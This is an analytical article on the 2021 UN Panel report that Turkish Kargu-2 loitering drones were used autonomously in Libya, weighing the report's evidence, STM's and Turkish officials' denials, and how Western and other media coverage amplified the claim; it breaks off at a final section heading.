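# Turkish claims that reports of a Kargu-2 "killer robot" in Libya were a Western smear campaign

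## What the UN report said about the Kargu-2, and on what evidence

In March 2021 a panel of United Nations investigators reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 attack drones had been used in Libya's civil war, and classed them as lethal autonomous weapons. When the passage on the drones became world news that May and June, their maker, the state-owned company STM, and İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's arms-procurement agency, denied that the Kargu-2 attacks without a human decision. Turkish commentary called the coverage a Western smear campaign, that is, a coordinated effort to damage a reputation by spreading claims known to be false or made without regard for the truth.

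### The war for Tripoli and the arms embargo

On 4 April 2019 armed groups under the commander Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord (GNA). By the end of the year the front had stalled. Haftar's forces controlled the roads into the capital, and their jets, attack helicopters and armed drones gave them the advantage in the air over most of the country. The GNA had some Bayraktar TB2s, large armed drones that Turkey had supplied, but Haftar's side shot them down easily with the Pantsir S-1, a mobile air-defence missile system from the United Arab Emirates.

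Turkey then intervened on a much larger scale. It signed a military agreement with the GNA on 27 November 2019 and sent frigates, air-defence missiles, howitzers, rocket launchers, jamming equipment and military advisers. On 27 March 2020 the GNA's prime minister announced an offensive, Operation Peace Storm, and by early June Haftar's forces had retreated from the outskirts of Tripoli.

This account of the war comes from the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021; 548 pages, UN symbol S/2021/229). The Panel consisted of six independent investigators who reported to the Security Council on breaches of the Libya sanctions, and it focused mainly on the arms embargo. Resolution 1970, which the Council adopted in 2011, obliges every state to keep weapons out of Libya, so the Panel considered each Turkish delivery a violation, whatever the weapon and however the GNA used it.

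The UN report behind the later press coverage accused several countries besides Turkey, including a leading Western power. The Panel listed transfers or military training by the Emirates, Jordan, Russia, Egypt and Syria, all for Haftar's benefit, and found the United States in breach for flying a captured Pantsir out of Libya.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone that carries an explosive charge and dives onto its target. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area until a target appears and then destroys itself in the attack. Such weapons have existed for decades. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case in the Red Cross's online casebook, reprints a Verge article of 3 June 2021 in which James Vincent gives the Israeli Harpy as the classic example. The Harpy can circle for up to nine hours,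 scanning for the radar signals of air-defence batteries, and it drops onto any it detects without a person selecting the particular radar. With other loitering munitions, an operator watches a video feed and picks the target, so the term alone does not show whether a person makes that choice.

Definitions of autonomous weapons depend on that choice. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), as Sari (2026) quotes it in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, uses the term for weapons that "select and engage" targets "without human intervention". States discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to Sari, the chair of their expert group proposed in June 2026 to define such a weapon as a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by the human operating it. An earlier draft from the same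 group, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), clarifies that a weapon still meets the description if a human operator has set the parameters of the target.

The same small attack drone could be an autonomous weapon in one use and not in another. If a soldier launches it to look for military trucks along a stretch of road, and its software picks out a truck and dives, it is an autonomous weapon on either wording, even though a human chose the road and the kind of target. If the soldier sees a truck on a screen and marks it, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way, it is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target. Under American military doctrine, which Sari also cites, it would be semi-autonomous.

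None of this wording is binding. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the characterization in the summer's draft report "workable and principled" and urged states not to weaken it. The group's chair later told a United Nations preparatory committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?". Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that the treaty's review conference agreed in November only to "elaborate" an instrument with no settled legal status. The Panel, writing in early 2021, had no agreed definition to apply. It offered none in the passage on the Kargu-2, and its list of abbreviations only spells out "LAWS" as lethal autonomous weapons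 systems.

### Paragraphs 63 and 64

The claim that made the news appears in two sentences of paragraph 63 and briefly again in paragraph 64. In the first sentence, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that, once the GNA had broken out of Tripoli, Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aerial vehicles (the Bayraktar TB2 and similar large drones) "or" by lethal autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2 and "other loitering munitions".

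The "or" leaves open how much each kind of weapon did. The sentence would be strictly true even if Bayraktars had carried out every attack. "Such as" presents the Kargu-2 as one example of a class, but "other loitering munitions" makes the limits of that class unclear, because it suggests that loitering munitions in general belong in it. The Panel calls the Kargu-2 simply a "loitering munition" elsewhere in the document, both in its table of embargo violations and in the title of annex 30. "Remotely engaged" is also ambiguous. It may mean only "from a distance", but it would also be a natural way to describe a person steering the drone over a radio link.

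In the second and most important sentence, the Panel wrote that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition, which amounted to "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". Soldiers call a missile "fire and forget" when it guides itself to a target that someone chose before launch. Adding "find" implies that the weapon also looks for the target, which is very close to what the ICRC means by "select". The past tense also matters, because "were programmed" describes how somebody had set up the drones in Libya and so goes beyond what a sales brochure could have told the Panel about the model.

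Still, a drone that does not require a data link may have one during an attack, and its operator may use it. Vincent made this point in the article that Rešlová reprints, writing that the drones had been set up to work offline but that "whether the attacks took place without connectivity is unclear". Even a missing link would not prove that software chose the target, since a drone can lose contact after its operator has marked a truck and still finish the dive.

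In paragraph 64, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya used "and" instead of the earlier "or", writing that the retreating units suffered "continual harassment from the unmanned combat aerial vehicles and lethal autonomous weapons systems". This wording is firmer and counts against the Turkish side, because it asserts that weapons the Panel regarded as autonomous took part in the pursuit. The Panel did not say whether GNA fighters or Turkish personnel launched them, or address whether a person had approved the target in any given attack.

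Paragraph 64 also contains the phrase that did most to suggest a death toll. The Panel wrote that the big drones and the autonomous weapons together were proving highly effective against the Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems, and that "These suffered significant casualties, even when used in a passive electro-optical role". The grammar suggests that "These" refers to the Pantsir systems, though Vincent took the casualties to be Haftar's forces in general. The word comes directly after the mention of the Pantsirs, and only equipment can be "used in a passive electro-optical role", which means that its crew tracks aircraft by camera with the radar off, leaving less for jamming to disrupt. The next sentence begins by describing the Pantsir threat as "negated". Trimble also read the passage this way in the Aviation Week article *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode*. "Casualties"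 is an odd word for lost vehicles, and crews may well have died in them, but the sentence doesn't report that a Kargu-2 killed anyone.

The two paragraphs on the Kargu-2 contain no date or place for a strike, no victim, no witness, no description of wreckage and no confirmed case of a drone choosing its own target. The Panel gave much more detail about other incidents when it had the material. For the attack on the Tripoli Military Academy on 4 January 2020, which killed 30 students by the Panel's count, the annexes include a Libyan technical report that identifies the missile as a Blue Arrow 7 from fragments at the site. For the cargo ship Bana, which carried Turkish howitzers to Tripoli, the Panel had written testimony from three crew members, tracking data, a fuel receipt from the port and photographs of the guns on board.

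"The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," the weapons analyst Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge, in the article that Rešlová reprints. If he is right, film of a strike or a wrecked rotor could show that the drone was in Libya and exploded, but not who or what had picked the target. To establish that, an investigator would want the drone's software settings, a flight log, or an account from someone present at the launch. Kallenborn thought the Panel's wording "heavily implies" that machine-learning software had been used in the attacks. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, said that the Kargu-2 "is open to being used in an autonomous way" but that "we don't necessarily know if it was". He also noted that long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, which makes it even harder to attribute any loss to one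 type of weapon. McDonald's position fits the text better, because the Panel only implied autonomous use, though it may have known more than it printed.

### The footnotes

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya gave its sources for paragraphs 60 to 65 in a single footnote, number 43, attached to the heading above them. The Panel said it had "developed" the passage from confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, a policy brief from the PRIO Cyprus Centre, its own continuing analysis, a Middle East Institute article on how Turkey won the war for Tripoli, and "social media commentary". A confidential military source might have known how the drones were programmed, but a social media commentator almost certainly would not. Because the footnote covers six paragraphs on subjects ranging from frigates to troop morale, readers cannot tell which of these sources, if any, supports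 the sentence on programming.

Trimble reported that a footnote tied the Kargu-2 claim to "a single confidential source", but this looks like a misreading. He appears to mean note 47, which reads "Confidential source" and stands at the end of paragraph 63, after a sentence about the Koral, a Turkish electronic-warfare system that jammed the drones of Haftar's forces. The Panel's table of violations supports linking the note to the Koral, because its entry for that system cites "confidential sources" and no annex. Trimble's reading is still possible, since a note at the end of a paragraph can cover more than the last sentence. But if note 47 belongs to the Koral, the Kargu-2 claim, that the drones "were programmed" to attack without a link, has no footnote of its own and is hardly better sourced than Trimble reported.

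The same table, which covers arms transfers to the GNA's side, lists the Kargu-2 with Turkey as the responsible state and 27 May 2020 as the "date identified". That is the day the Panel placed the drone in Libya, and it may have arrived earlier. The date is two months after the offensive began in March and about a week before Haftar's forces left the Tripoli area, which is consistent with the GNA using the drone against retreating forces. It does not support accounts that put a Kargu-2 attack in March 2020, and the Panel did not date any strike by the drone.

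The table refers to annex 30 for details. The annex is a one-page image, and text extraction recovers only its title, "Infographic for STM Kargu-2 loitering munition". The Panel explained in paragraph 76 that such infographics set out the details and evidence of the major embargo violations. The annex's stated purpose was therefore to document the weapon's transfer to Libya. The title doesn't show whether the image also covers how the weapon chose its targets.

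### The Panel's method and its letters

The Panel described its demanding standards of evidence in annex 3. It called for verified documents, concrete evidence and on-site observation wherever possible, and otherwise for corroboration from several independent sources. It would not use social media as evidence without such corroboration. Where naming a source would endanger someone, it kept the material in secure UN archives. At least five of the six members had to agree to the text. By these standards, the sentence about programming should rest on more than rumour, and a defender of the Panel can fairly argue that unpublished proof may exist.

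There are reasons not to give that too much weight. The strictest rules in the annex, including a minimum number of source types for attacks with explosive weapons, apply to harm to civilians and other breaches of humanitarian law, and the Panel did not present the Kargu-2 attacks as such a breach. Paragraphs 60 to 65 were meant to "illustrate" how embargo violations had changed the course of the war. The Panel generally wrote that it "finds" something when it reached a formal conclusion, and that word doesn't appear in these six paragraphs. Its formal charge concerning the Kargu-2 was that Turkey had transferred the drone to Libya. The Panel mentioned the drone's autonomy in passing, in an account of why one side won.

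The UN Panel of Experts on Libya also had poor access. The pandemic restricted travel, and the Panel reached Libya only in late November 2020, months after the retreat. The obvious witnesses were the men in the convoys, but the Panel recorded sending seven letters to Haftar's forces over its two mandate periods and receiving no reply. Some of the men in the convoys may have talked in confidence.

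According to Annex 5, the Panel sent the Turkish government 11 letters between February 2020 and February 2021 and received 3 replies. In the same period it wrote once to the Presidency of Defence Industries, the procurement agency that Demir headed, and got no answer. The agency had not answered a letter in the previous period either. Governments as a whole, including Turkey's, replied more often, with 116 replies to 205 letters. In the body of the report, the Panel found Turkey, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates in "repeated non-compliance" with the Security Council's call for information about arms supplies.

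| Recipient | Letters, Oct 2019 – Feb 2020 | Replies | Letters, Feb 2020 – Feb 2021 | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish government | 8 | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| Presidency of Defence Industries | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Haftar's forces | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| STM | not on the list | – | not on the list | – |

These numbers weaken any complaint from Ankara that the Panel relied on anonymous sources and ignored the Turkish account, because the government had a channel to the Panel and mostly didn't use it. It's unclear how much they prove about the Kargu-2, since the annex gives only totals and doesn't show whether any of the letters asked about the drone or its software. Turkey's silence about arms shipments that the embargo forbade also doesn't amount to an admission about how the drone selects targets.

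STM has the stronger complaint, because its name is missing from both lists of companies that the Panel contacted. Other Turkish firms, including the vehicle maker BMC and the military contractor Sadat, are listed and replied. Annex 3 says that an opportunity to reply "should be the norm" for people and entities that the Panel names, because being named can itself do harm. The rule is mainly meant for sanctions cases, and the Panel held Turkey responsible for the transfer and did not accuse STM of breaking the embargo. But it did describe the company's product as a lethal autonomous weapon that had been programmed to attack without a data link to its operator, and STM was best placed to explain what the software could do. Writing to the company would have taken little effort, and the denial it issued in June 2021 might then have been part of the record from the start.

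The UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1973* (2022) appeared a year after the controversy. Neither its summary nor its table of contents mentions the Kargu-2, STM or autonomous weapons. The summary refers to an updated list of the types of arms that had reached Libya illegally, which could well include the drone again, and a footnote mentions two corrigenda to the 2021 report. If the Panel ever defended, corrected or withdrew its sentence about the programming, it did not include that among its main findings.

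## What STM and Turkish officials said about human control

In June 2021 Özgür Güleryüz, STM's chief executive, told Nikkei Asia that an attack by the Kargu-2 depends on "a manual operator pressing a button", and that the operator can cancel it at any time before the drone strikes. He said the drone used autonomy only for "navigational purposes and differentiating humans, animals, vehicles". EurAsian Times, a defence news site that relayed the interview, also quoted him as saying that autonomous technologies were advancing fast "but we are not there yet". He said STM believed on ethical grounds that a human should be "in the loop", meaning that a person should take part in the decision to attack.

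İsmail Demir, whose agency had commissioned the drone, said by contrast that "technologically, we can put this capability on the field", but that Turkish forces never engage a target they cannot determine with 100% certainty (*Demir Denies UN Report*, on the Turkish defence news site TurDef). He said the armed forces had an unambiguous procedure for giving the final order, so there was "no possibility" of an autonomous attack. On 24 June 2021 he told the newspaper Daily Sabah that the Kargu "decides and is commanded completely with human initiative", and that Turkey has the capability but did not install it in the product (Erbay and Aslan, 2021, *Turkey to roll out defense products as foreign interest gains pace*).

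The most specific account of the drone's use in Libya came from anonymous Turkish military sources in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (June 2021). They confirmed that Kargu-2s had been used there multiple times. They said the drones flew autonomously only as far as the target area, and operators on the ground then decided whether to strike.

In a 21 July 2021 press release about an export contract, STM (2021) wrote that human operators had complete control of every mission, "limiting the platform's autonomy to navigational purposes only".

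### Incapable, forbidden, or simply not done

These statements mix three claims: that the Kargu-2 cannot select and attack a target on its own, that Turkish rules forbid it, and that it did not happen in Libya. If the drone cannot do it, then it did not happen in Libya. But the drone could have the capability even if it did not happen in Libya, because operators may never have used it, with or without a rule against it.

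| Speaker and outlet | Can the drone do it? | Do rules forbid it? | Did it happen in Libya? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Güleryüz, in EurAsian Times | Suggests not ("not there yet") | Gives STM's ethical view | Denies autonomous attack in general terms |
| Demir, in TurDef | Technically possible | Yes | "No possibility", which he infers from the rules |
| Demir, to Erbay and Aslan | Turkey could, but left it out of the product | Turkey is "extremely sensitive" about targets | No specific remark |
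| Military sources, in Al-Monitor | No claim of incapacity | Yes, the drones were not "allowed" to | No, operators decided |
| STM, July 2021 | No, autonomy is for navigation only | Cites a design principle | No mention |

STM and Demir both indicated that the Kargu-2 as sold could not attack a target of its own choosing. Güleryüz seemed to go further and suggest that the technology itself was not ready, which is hard to sustain given Demir's concession that Turkey could field the capability. Güleryüz's "we are not there yet" might still describe STM's product. On the most charitable reading, Turkish engineers knew how to build the capability, but the Kargu-2 on sale in June 2021 did not include it. That would be a choice of software, however, which can differ between batches of the same drone. Demir spoke of the product in general, over a year after the fighting around Tripoli, and STM's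 July release mentions that the company had been upgrading the Kargu since 2018.

Four months earlier, in February 2021, Demir had presented autonomous fire as progress. Defense Mirror's *Turkish Drones to Fire Autonomously at Targets in Near Future* (2021) reports that he told Daily Sabah that Turkey's armed drones would soon be able to fire at targets on their own. The article concerns the Bayraktar and Akıncı, which are much larger than the Kargu-2, and Demir did not elaborate, so he may not have meant firing without a human decision. If he did, the remark slightly supports the Turkish case on Libya, since he placed the capability in the future, but it also weakens any suggestion that Ankara ruled out such weapons on principle.

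Demir described how the Turkish Armed Forces give a final order, but that rule may not have applied to the drones in Libya. The Panel never said who launched them, and the GNA's own fighters were outside the Turkish chain of command. The rule also doesn't show whether soldiers followed it. The phrase "100% determined" leaves unclear whether a person or a program must be certain, though Demir's remark about the final order suggests a person.

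The claim about Libya itself therefore rests on the anonymous sources. They may well have known the facts, since Turkey supplied the drones and had advisers in the country. But they also had an obvious interest in making the claim, and Al-Monitor did not report whether any of them had been present at a launch. The TurDef article stresses that the UN allegation came from people whose names the Panel kept confidential, but the best Turkish evidence against the allegation also comes from unnamed sources.

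The speakers don't agree on the details either. Demir told TurDef that navigation to the target also happens under human control, while STM and the military sources said navigation was the part the drone does by itself. This may be loose wording, since a person can supervise an automatic flight. The discrepancy over recognition is more important, because a drone that can tell people from animals has the first thing it needs to pick a target, even if a person must always approve the strike. In June Güleryüz listed telling people, animals and vehicles apart among the uses of autonomy. In July STM said autonomy was for "navigational purposes only", yet the same release credited the drone with a "target recognition system".

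### What the operator's button might do

The button Güleryüz described gives a human control over an attack only if the person pressing it has already chosen a specific truck or person to attack. A button that only launches the drone doesn't provide that control, because the software still has to find the target.

If the button instead approves a target, the software draws a box around a figure on the screen and waits for the operator to press it. The weapon is then not autonomous under the definition, because a person intervenes before the attack. This may still be a poor safeguard, since an operator with a small picture and a few seconds to decide could end up approving nearly everything the software proposes.

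An operator who presses a button to start the dive may or may not have chosen the target. The operator has chosen it if they have already marked a vehicle, but if the button only switches the drone into an attack mode, the software selects the target by attacking whichever vehicle it recognises.

STM's promotional videos suggest that the Kargu-2 attacks under human control. Olivier Dujardin, an analyst at the French intelligence think tank CF2R, described them in Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*. The operator flies the drone from a tablet, and the software seems to recognise people and vehicles. The operator marks one of them by hand, the drone follows it automatically, and on a further order it dives without steering from the ground. The data link stays open so that the operator can call off the attack or make the drone destroy itself.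 Dujardin compares this to a fire-and-forget missile, and argues that automating the dive means the operator doesn't need a skilled pilot's training and lets the drone survive jamming in the last seconds before impact. The videos are the best public evidence of how STM meant people to use the weapon, but they don't rule out other modes, and customers do not always use a weapon as demonstrated.

The option to cancel, which Güleryüz stressed, matters less than it seems. In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints, the International Committee of the Red Cross described the autonomous weapons of the time as mostly working under "close human supervision", so it evidently counts a weapon as autonomous even when a person is supervising it and could stop it. Cancelling also requires a working radio link. The Panel had written that the drones could attack without one, and neither Güleryüz nor Demir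 explained what a Kargu-2 does when it loses its link. It might fly home, blow itself up, finish a dive on a target the operator had already marked, or keep looking for a target. Only the last would fully support the Panel's description, "fire, forget and find". STM's July release lists a return-home function, self-destruction and countermeasures against jamming, but not which of them a lost link triggers.

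The drone's advertised range supports STM's account. The company's 2020 specifications list a top speed of 72 km/h, an endurance of 30 minutes and a range of 5 km. At top speed, the drone could fly up to 36 km in that time. Dujardin takes the 5 km to be the reach of the radio link, which would mean that STM advertised the drone as useful only within radio range of its operator.

### How STM had described the drone

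Before the dispute, STM used the word "autonomous" freely. Around the start of 2018, its in-house think tank, STM ThinkTech, introduced the Kargu in Turkish as an "autonomous rotary-wing attack" drone. It also called the Togan, a reconnaissance and surveillance drone in the same family, autonomous, so the word does not by itself mean that a drone decides whom to attack.

Murat İkinci, Güleryüz's predecessor, went further in Daily Sabah's *Domestically-developed kamikaze drones to join Turkish army’s inventory as of 2020* (2019), saying that all the drones in a Kargu squadron had artificial intelligence and facial recognition. Picking out a particular face would be a strong form of target selection. But the same article lists a weight of "less than 70 kilograms" and a range of 15 km, while specifications from a year later list about 7 kg and 5 km. Either İkinci was exaggerating or the newspapers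 misreported him, so the remark is weak evidence either way. Dujardin doubts the feature because recognising a face from a few metres away is far easier than doing it in real time, over a complex scene, on a computer small enough for this drone to carry.

The description closest in time to the Libyan fighting is a product text, *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020), which the drone trade site sUAS News published that November. It mentions "both autonomous and manual modes", onboard machine-learning algorithms, and "Autonomous and Precise Hit with Minimal Collateral Damage". In June 2021 The Verge quoted matching language from STM, which also said the drone could respond to targets such as "vehicle, person etc." STM's website at that time, as Trimble summarised it, described an autonomous mode in which the quadcopter uses artificial intelligence to identify a target and detonates its charge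 on arrival. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law at Exeter, concluded in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the weapon was designed to select and engage human targets.

STM's own words could reasonably be read to mean that the Kargu-2 could attack by itself, though "autonomous hit" could also refer to the unassisted dive in the videos. Anyone who thought in 2021 that the drone could attack by itself got the idea from the manufacturer at least as much as from the UN.

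STM has since rewritten the text. The company now says on its product page, *KARGU*, that the operator "fully" performs the strike, and it has replaced the old line about an autonomous hit with "Beyond Line of Sight Precision Strike with minimum collateral damage". The page's web address still contains the words "autonomous tactical multi rotor attack UAV".

The rewriting looks like damage control, but the older text may not have been accurate. By June 2021, according to Al-Monitor, STM was describing the Kargu-2 as able to work in groups of up to 20. A month later, the company listed swarm operations among its research programmes, and it held its first live-ammunition test with 20 Kargus in January 2026. If STM advertised swarms years before they were ready, it may have done the same with autonomous attack. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*,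 a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says that a contractor's boasts about artificial intelligence are often about as credible as a malign actor's assurance that a human is always in the loop.

### Newer versions of the Kargu

STM's recent material is useful mainly for showing how much the company is willing to describe as "human control". It cannot show what the 2020 model could do.

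STM's *Second Export Success of KARGU with Armour-Piercing Warhead* (June 2025) described the drone as "completely under the control of the operator", who can choose to strike after detecting and confirming the target's location. Five weeks later STM (2025) released a video in which six Kargus detect a mock vehicle and a group of people. The swarm splits automatically, and three drones with anti-personnel warheads dive at the people while three with armour-piercing warheads dive at the vehicle. STM wrote that each drone can make "its own decisions" without a central command unit, and did not mention an operator approving either target.

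On the same day, STM (2025) announced a Kargu that homes in on radio signals. Güleryüz called it a "fully autonomous" electronic-warfare solution, then said that in field tests it had located the pilot of a hostile drone and dived on the target "under operator control". The two phrases are compatible if the software searches and a person orders the attack. STM's brochure *KARGU* describes this arrangement, in which the drone detects the transmitter autonomously and neutralises it under "man-in-the-loop control". The Israeli Harpy, by contrast, attacks the radar it finds without an operator's approval.

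The 2026 test is harder to classify because STM calls the targets "designated" but does not say who designated them. STM's *Swarm UAVs Score Direct Hits in Live Ammunition Test* (2026) reports that twenty drones flew to the area, divided themselves among three targets and attacked together "upon a single operator command". A person may have chosen the targets beforehand, in which case the software only decided which drone went where, or the swarm may have found them itself, in which case the operator approved all three targets and the use of twenty warheads with one command. Güleryüz's 2021 statement also did not make clear whether a person or the software chooses the target of a single drone.

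### Why outsiders could not settle it

In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), Zachary Kallenborn, the analyst who had pointed out that a Kargu-2 looks the same in either mode, said he was sure that the drone could attack people autonomously, though not that it had. He thought the only remaining question was whether an operator had chosen that mode against people, and he agreed that this would be difficult to verify. But his confidence about what the weapon can do seems to come from STM's advertising, and Demir said that the function was not in the product, so the capability needs checking as well as the use.

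Dujardin argues that to know a drone was flying without a data link, somebody would have had to monitor its transmissions, with the right equipment and advance knowledge of its frequencies. Witnesses on the ground in Libya were unlikely to have had either. He suspects that the Panel extrapolated from STM's documentation. His argument is convincing against eyewitness reports but weaker against the Panel's actual sentence, which was about how the drones had been programmed. A soldier who had prepared them for launch could have known that without intercepting any transmissions.

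Dujardin also goes too far when he writes that the technology does not yet allow drones to attack on their own initiative. He accepts that they could recognise vehicles and people, and a drone that dives on the first vehicle it recognises already meets the Red Cross definition. UNIDIR uses a stricter standard in its commentary, reserving "true" autonomy for machines that can also do things like rank objectives and change tactics. It guesses that the Kargu-2s in Libya fell short of that.

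Even a complete radio recording would not have settled whether a person chose the target, since an open link might have carried only video while the software made the choice. An unexploded drone with readable memory would be far better evidence than wreckage, because an engineer could look for a function that attacks without approval, but finding it would prove only that the function existed. UNIDIR warns that even taking the hardware apart won't always be conclusive. The same recognition software could be used for attacks with or without human approval, with only a single setting changed.

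Logs would be the best evidence of whether an operator chose the targets. If the system recorded its commands, a time-stamped entry showing that an operator marked a target before the dive would establish human control of that strike, and a dive with no such entry would strongly support the Panel's account. The drone destroys itself when it attacks, but any records on its ground control unit could have survived. The GNA's fighters, the Turkish military or STM would have held them. Neither Güleryüz nor Demir offered any with their denials.

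## The charge of a Western campaign, checked against the coverage

The accusation that Western media were campaigning against the Kargu-2 comes mainly from one undated article on the Turkish defence site TurDef, which begins, "The Western media have started an anti-campaign for STM's Kargu-2 drone." TurDef wrote that an advocacy organisation had started the campaign "three weeks ago". This seems to refer to Human Rights Watch's *International Committee of the Red Cross Backs Killer Robot Ban*, published on 13 May 2021, which would date the TurDef article to around 3 June. According to TurDef, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had claimed that the Kargu-2 and Israel's Harop, another loitering munition, had served as autonomous weapons. It says the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, an American non-profit publication, then "used the article" but left out the Harop, and other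 Western media took up the story. Its only example of these other media is *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*, from the British newspaper The Independent.

İsmail Demir, the procurement chief, was vaguer. "There is an attempt to create such a perception," he said in remarks TurDef published, referring to the idea that Turkish drones hit targets indiscriminately. He added that he saw "the possibility of creating another perception here". He implied that somebody intended to mislead, but named no country, newspaper or organisation.

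The charge therefore comes mainly from one article on a specialist site, which is hardly a national position. Neither TurDef nor Demir used the word "smear", and there is little evidence that the larger Turkish newspapers or the state news agency made the same accusation in 2021. But TurDef made specific claims about who published what, and most of them can be checked.

In defending the drone, the article also repeats in its own voice the UN sentence about weapons "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", yet a few lines later it says the Kargu-2 "does not decide about the target". Its description of how the drone selects targets matches the Independent's almost word for word, so TurDef seems to have copied from the coverage it was criticising.

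### From the UN report to the headlines

The Panel's report is dated 8 March 2021, and its passage on the Kargu-2 got little attention for two months. Human Rights Watch quoted the Panel's phrase "hunted down and remotely engaged" on 13 May, which favours TurDef and means Trimble was not quite right that the passage "went unnoticed" until the Bulletin's article in late May.

TurDef was wrong about the ICRC. On 12 May the organisation's president, Peter Maurer, had called for new binding rules. Neither his speech, *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, nor the position the ICRC published the same day names a drone, manufacturer or country. Maurer's example of autonomous weapons already in use was the defence of warships against missiles. Human Rights Watch named the Kargu-2 and the Harop in an article with the Red Cross in its headline, which probably explains TurDef's mistake.

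Two articles published later in May made the passage news. Zachary Kallenborn, the weapons analyst, wrote *Was a flying killer robot used in Libya? Quite possibly* for the Bulletin, and New Scientist published *Drones may have attacked humans fully autonomously for the first time*. UNIDIR credits Kallenborn and the journalist David Hambling with the first reports of the incident.

General news outlets followed within days. Axios published *The age of killer robots may have already begun* on 29 May. NPR, the American public broadcaster, ran its story on 1 June, and the text is still on the site of its member station WRVO as *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021). The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) and bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* (2021) came out on 3 June,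 as did The Verge's sceptical article. The technology site Inverse ran the bluntest headline, *UN reports a killer drone hunted down humans all by itself*.

| Source | Doubt in the headline? | Doubt in the text? |
|---|---|---|
| *Was a flying killer robot used in Libya?* | Yes, "Quite possibly" | Yes, "may have been used" in the summary line |
| Axios | Yes, "may have" | Attack stated as fact in the first sentence, then "If confirmed" |
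| The Independent | Yes, "may have" | Yes in the first sentence, weaker in the second |
| NPR, on WRVO | No | Yes, "if confirmed", with two sceptical experts |
| The New York Times | Yes, "may have" | Yes, throughout |
| bne IntelliNews | Yes, "possibly" | Yes, autonomous or manual mode not established |
| Trimble | No | Yes, "may have attacked" |
| Inverse | No | No, the opening presents it as a UN finding |

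Most of these outlets mentioned the doubt somewhere in their stories, and the example TurDef cited was among the more careful. But many people read only headlines, and adding "UN says" to an unqualified headline made the Panel sound surer than it was. NPR may have reconsidered its headline. The web address of Connecticut Public's copy of the NPR story, *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021), contains what looks like an earlier headline about a "first battlefield killing", but the current headline doesn't mention a killing.

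### How the claim grew

Some of the distortion came from cuts to the Panel's sentence, which had left open whether large drones or autonomous weapons carried out the attacks. Human Rights Watch left out the large drones and attributed the hunting down to the Kargu-2 alone. In *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on such weapons, went further. It replaced "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or" with an ellipsis, which hid the alternative from readers, and said that the UN had "revealed" the use of autonomous weapons. Axios used an ellipsis to remove "remotely" from "remotely engaged", the only word in the phrase that could suggest a person was controlling the weapon.

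These cuts are the best textual evidence for the Turkish complaint. The Campaign's cut is the worst, because the missing words changed the meaning and the group had an interest in the stronger version. Whoever shortened the sentence may have thought the big drones irrelevant to a statement about autonomous weapons, but the cut would still be careless, and it helped the Campaign's case.

Business Insider introduced a different error on 30 May with the headline "A Rogue Killer Drone 'Hunted Down' a Human Target Without Being Instructed To" (Zitser, 2021). The Panel had written nearly the opposite, that the weapons "were programmed to attack". If a weapon attacks whatever matches its programming, no operator chooses the particular target, but the weapon is still doing what it was programmed to do. The Independent used almost the same phrase as Business Insider, but qualified it with "may have".

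The word "rogue" confused even people inclined to think badly of drones. Upstate Drone Action, an American group that opposes armed drones, reposted Zitser's article with a note from its editor, who was "not sure I buy it as stated" and couldn't tell whether the drone had attacked its own side. The note suggests that this group was not coordinating its message with the press.

Outlets outside the West exaggerated at least as much. On 31 May the site Military Africa stated in *World in shock as “killer drone” hunts and kill on its own* (Lionel, 2021) that the drone had killed a human target. The Panel had reported no such death. A year later the Indian outlet Editorji wrote in *This military drone with AI attacks enemies without operator's command* that the Kargu had "reportedly attacked a soldier" without a command, citing a Bulgarian military website that cited the UN.

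This kind of copying explains much of why the coverage looked uniform. Kallenborn's remark that a death in an autonomous attack would be a "historic first known case" appears in The Independent, the NPR story and bne IntelliNews. bne IntelliNews also reproduced NPR's explanation of "fire, forget and find" word for word. *Drone Used in Libya May Have Attacked Soldiers Without Human Control*, an article on the magazine site Complex, pointed readers to NPR and the New York Times. Newsrooms that take a striking story from one another will produce a burst of similar articles without anyone organising it.

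### Who corrected it

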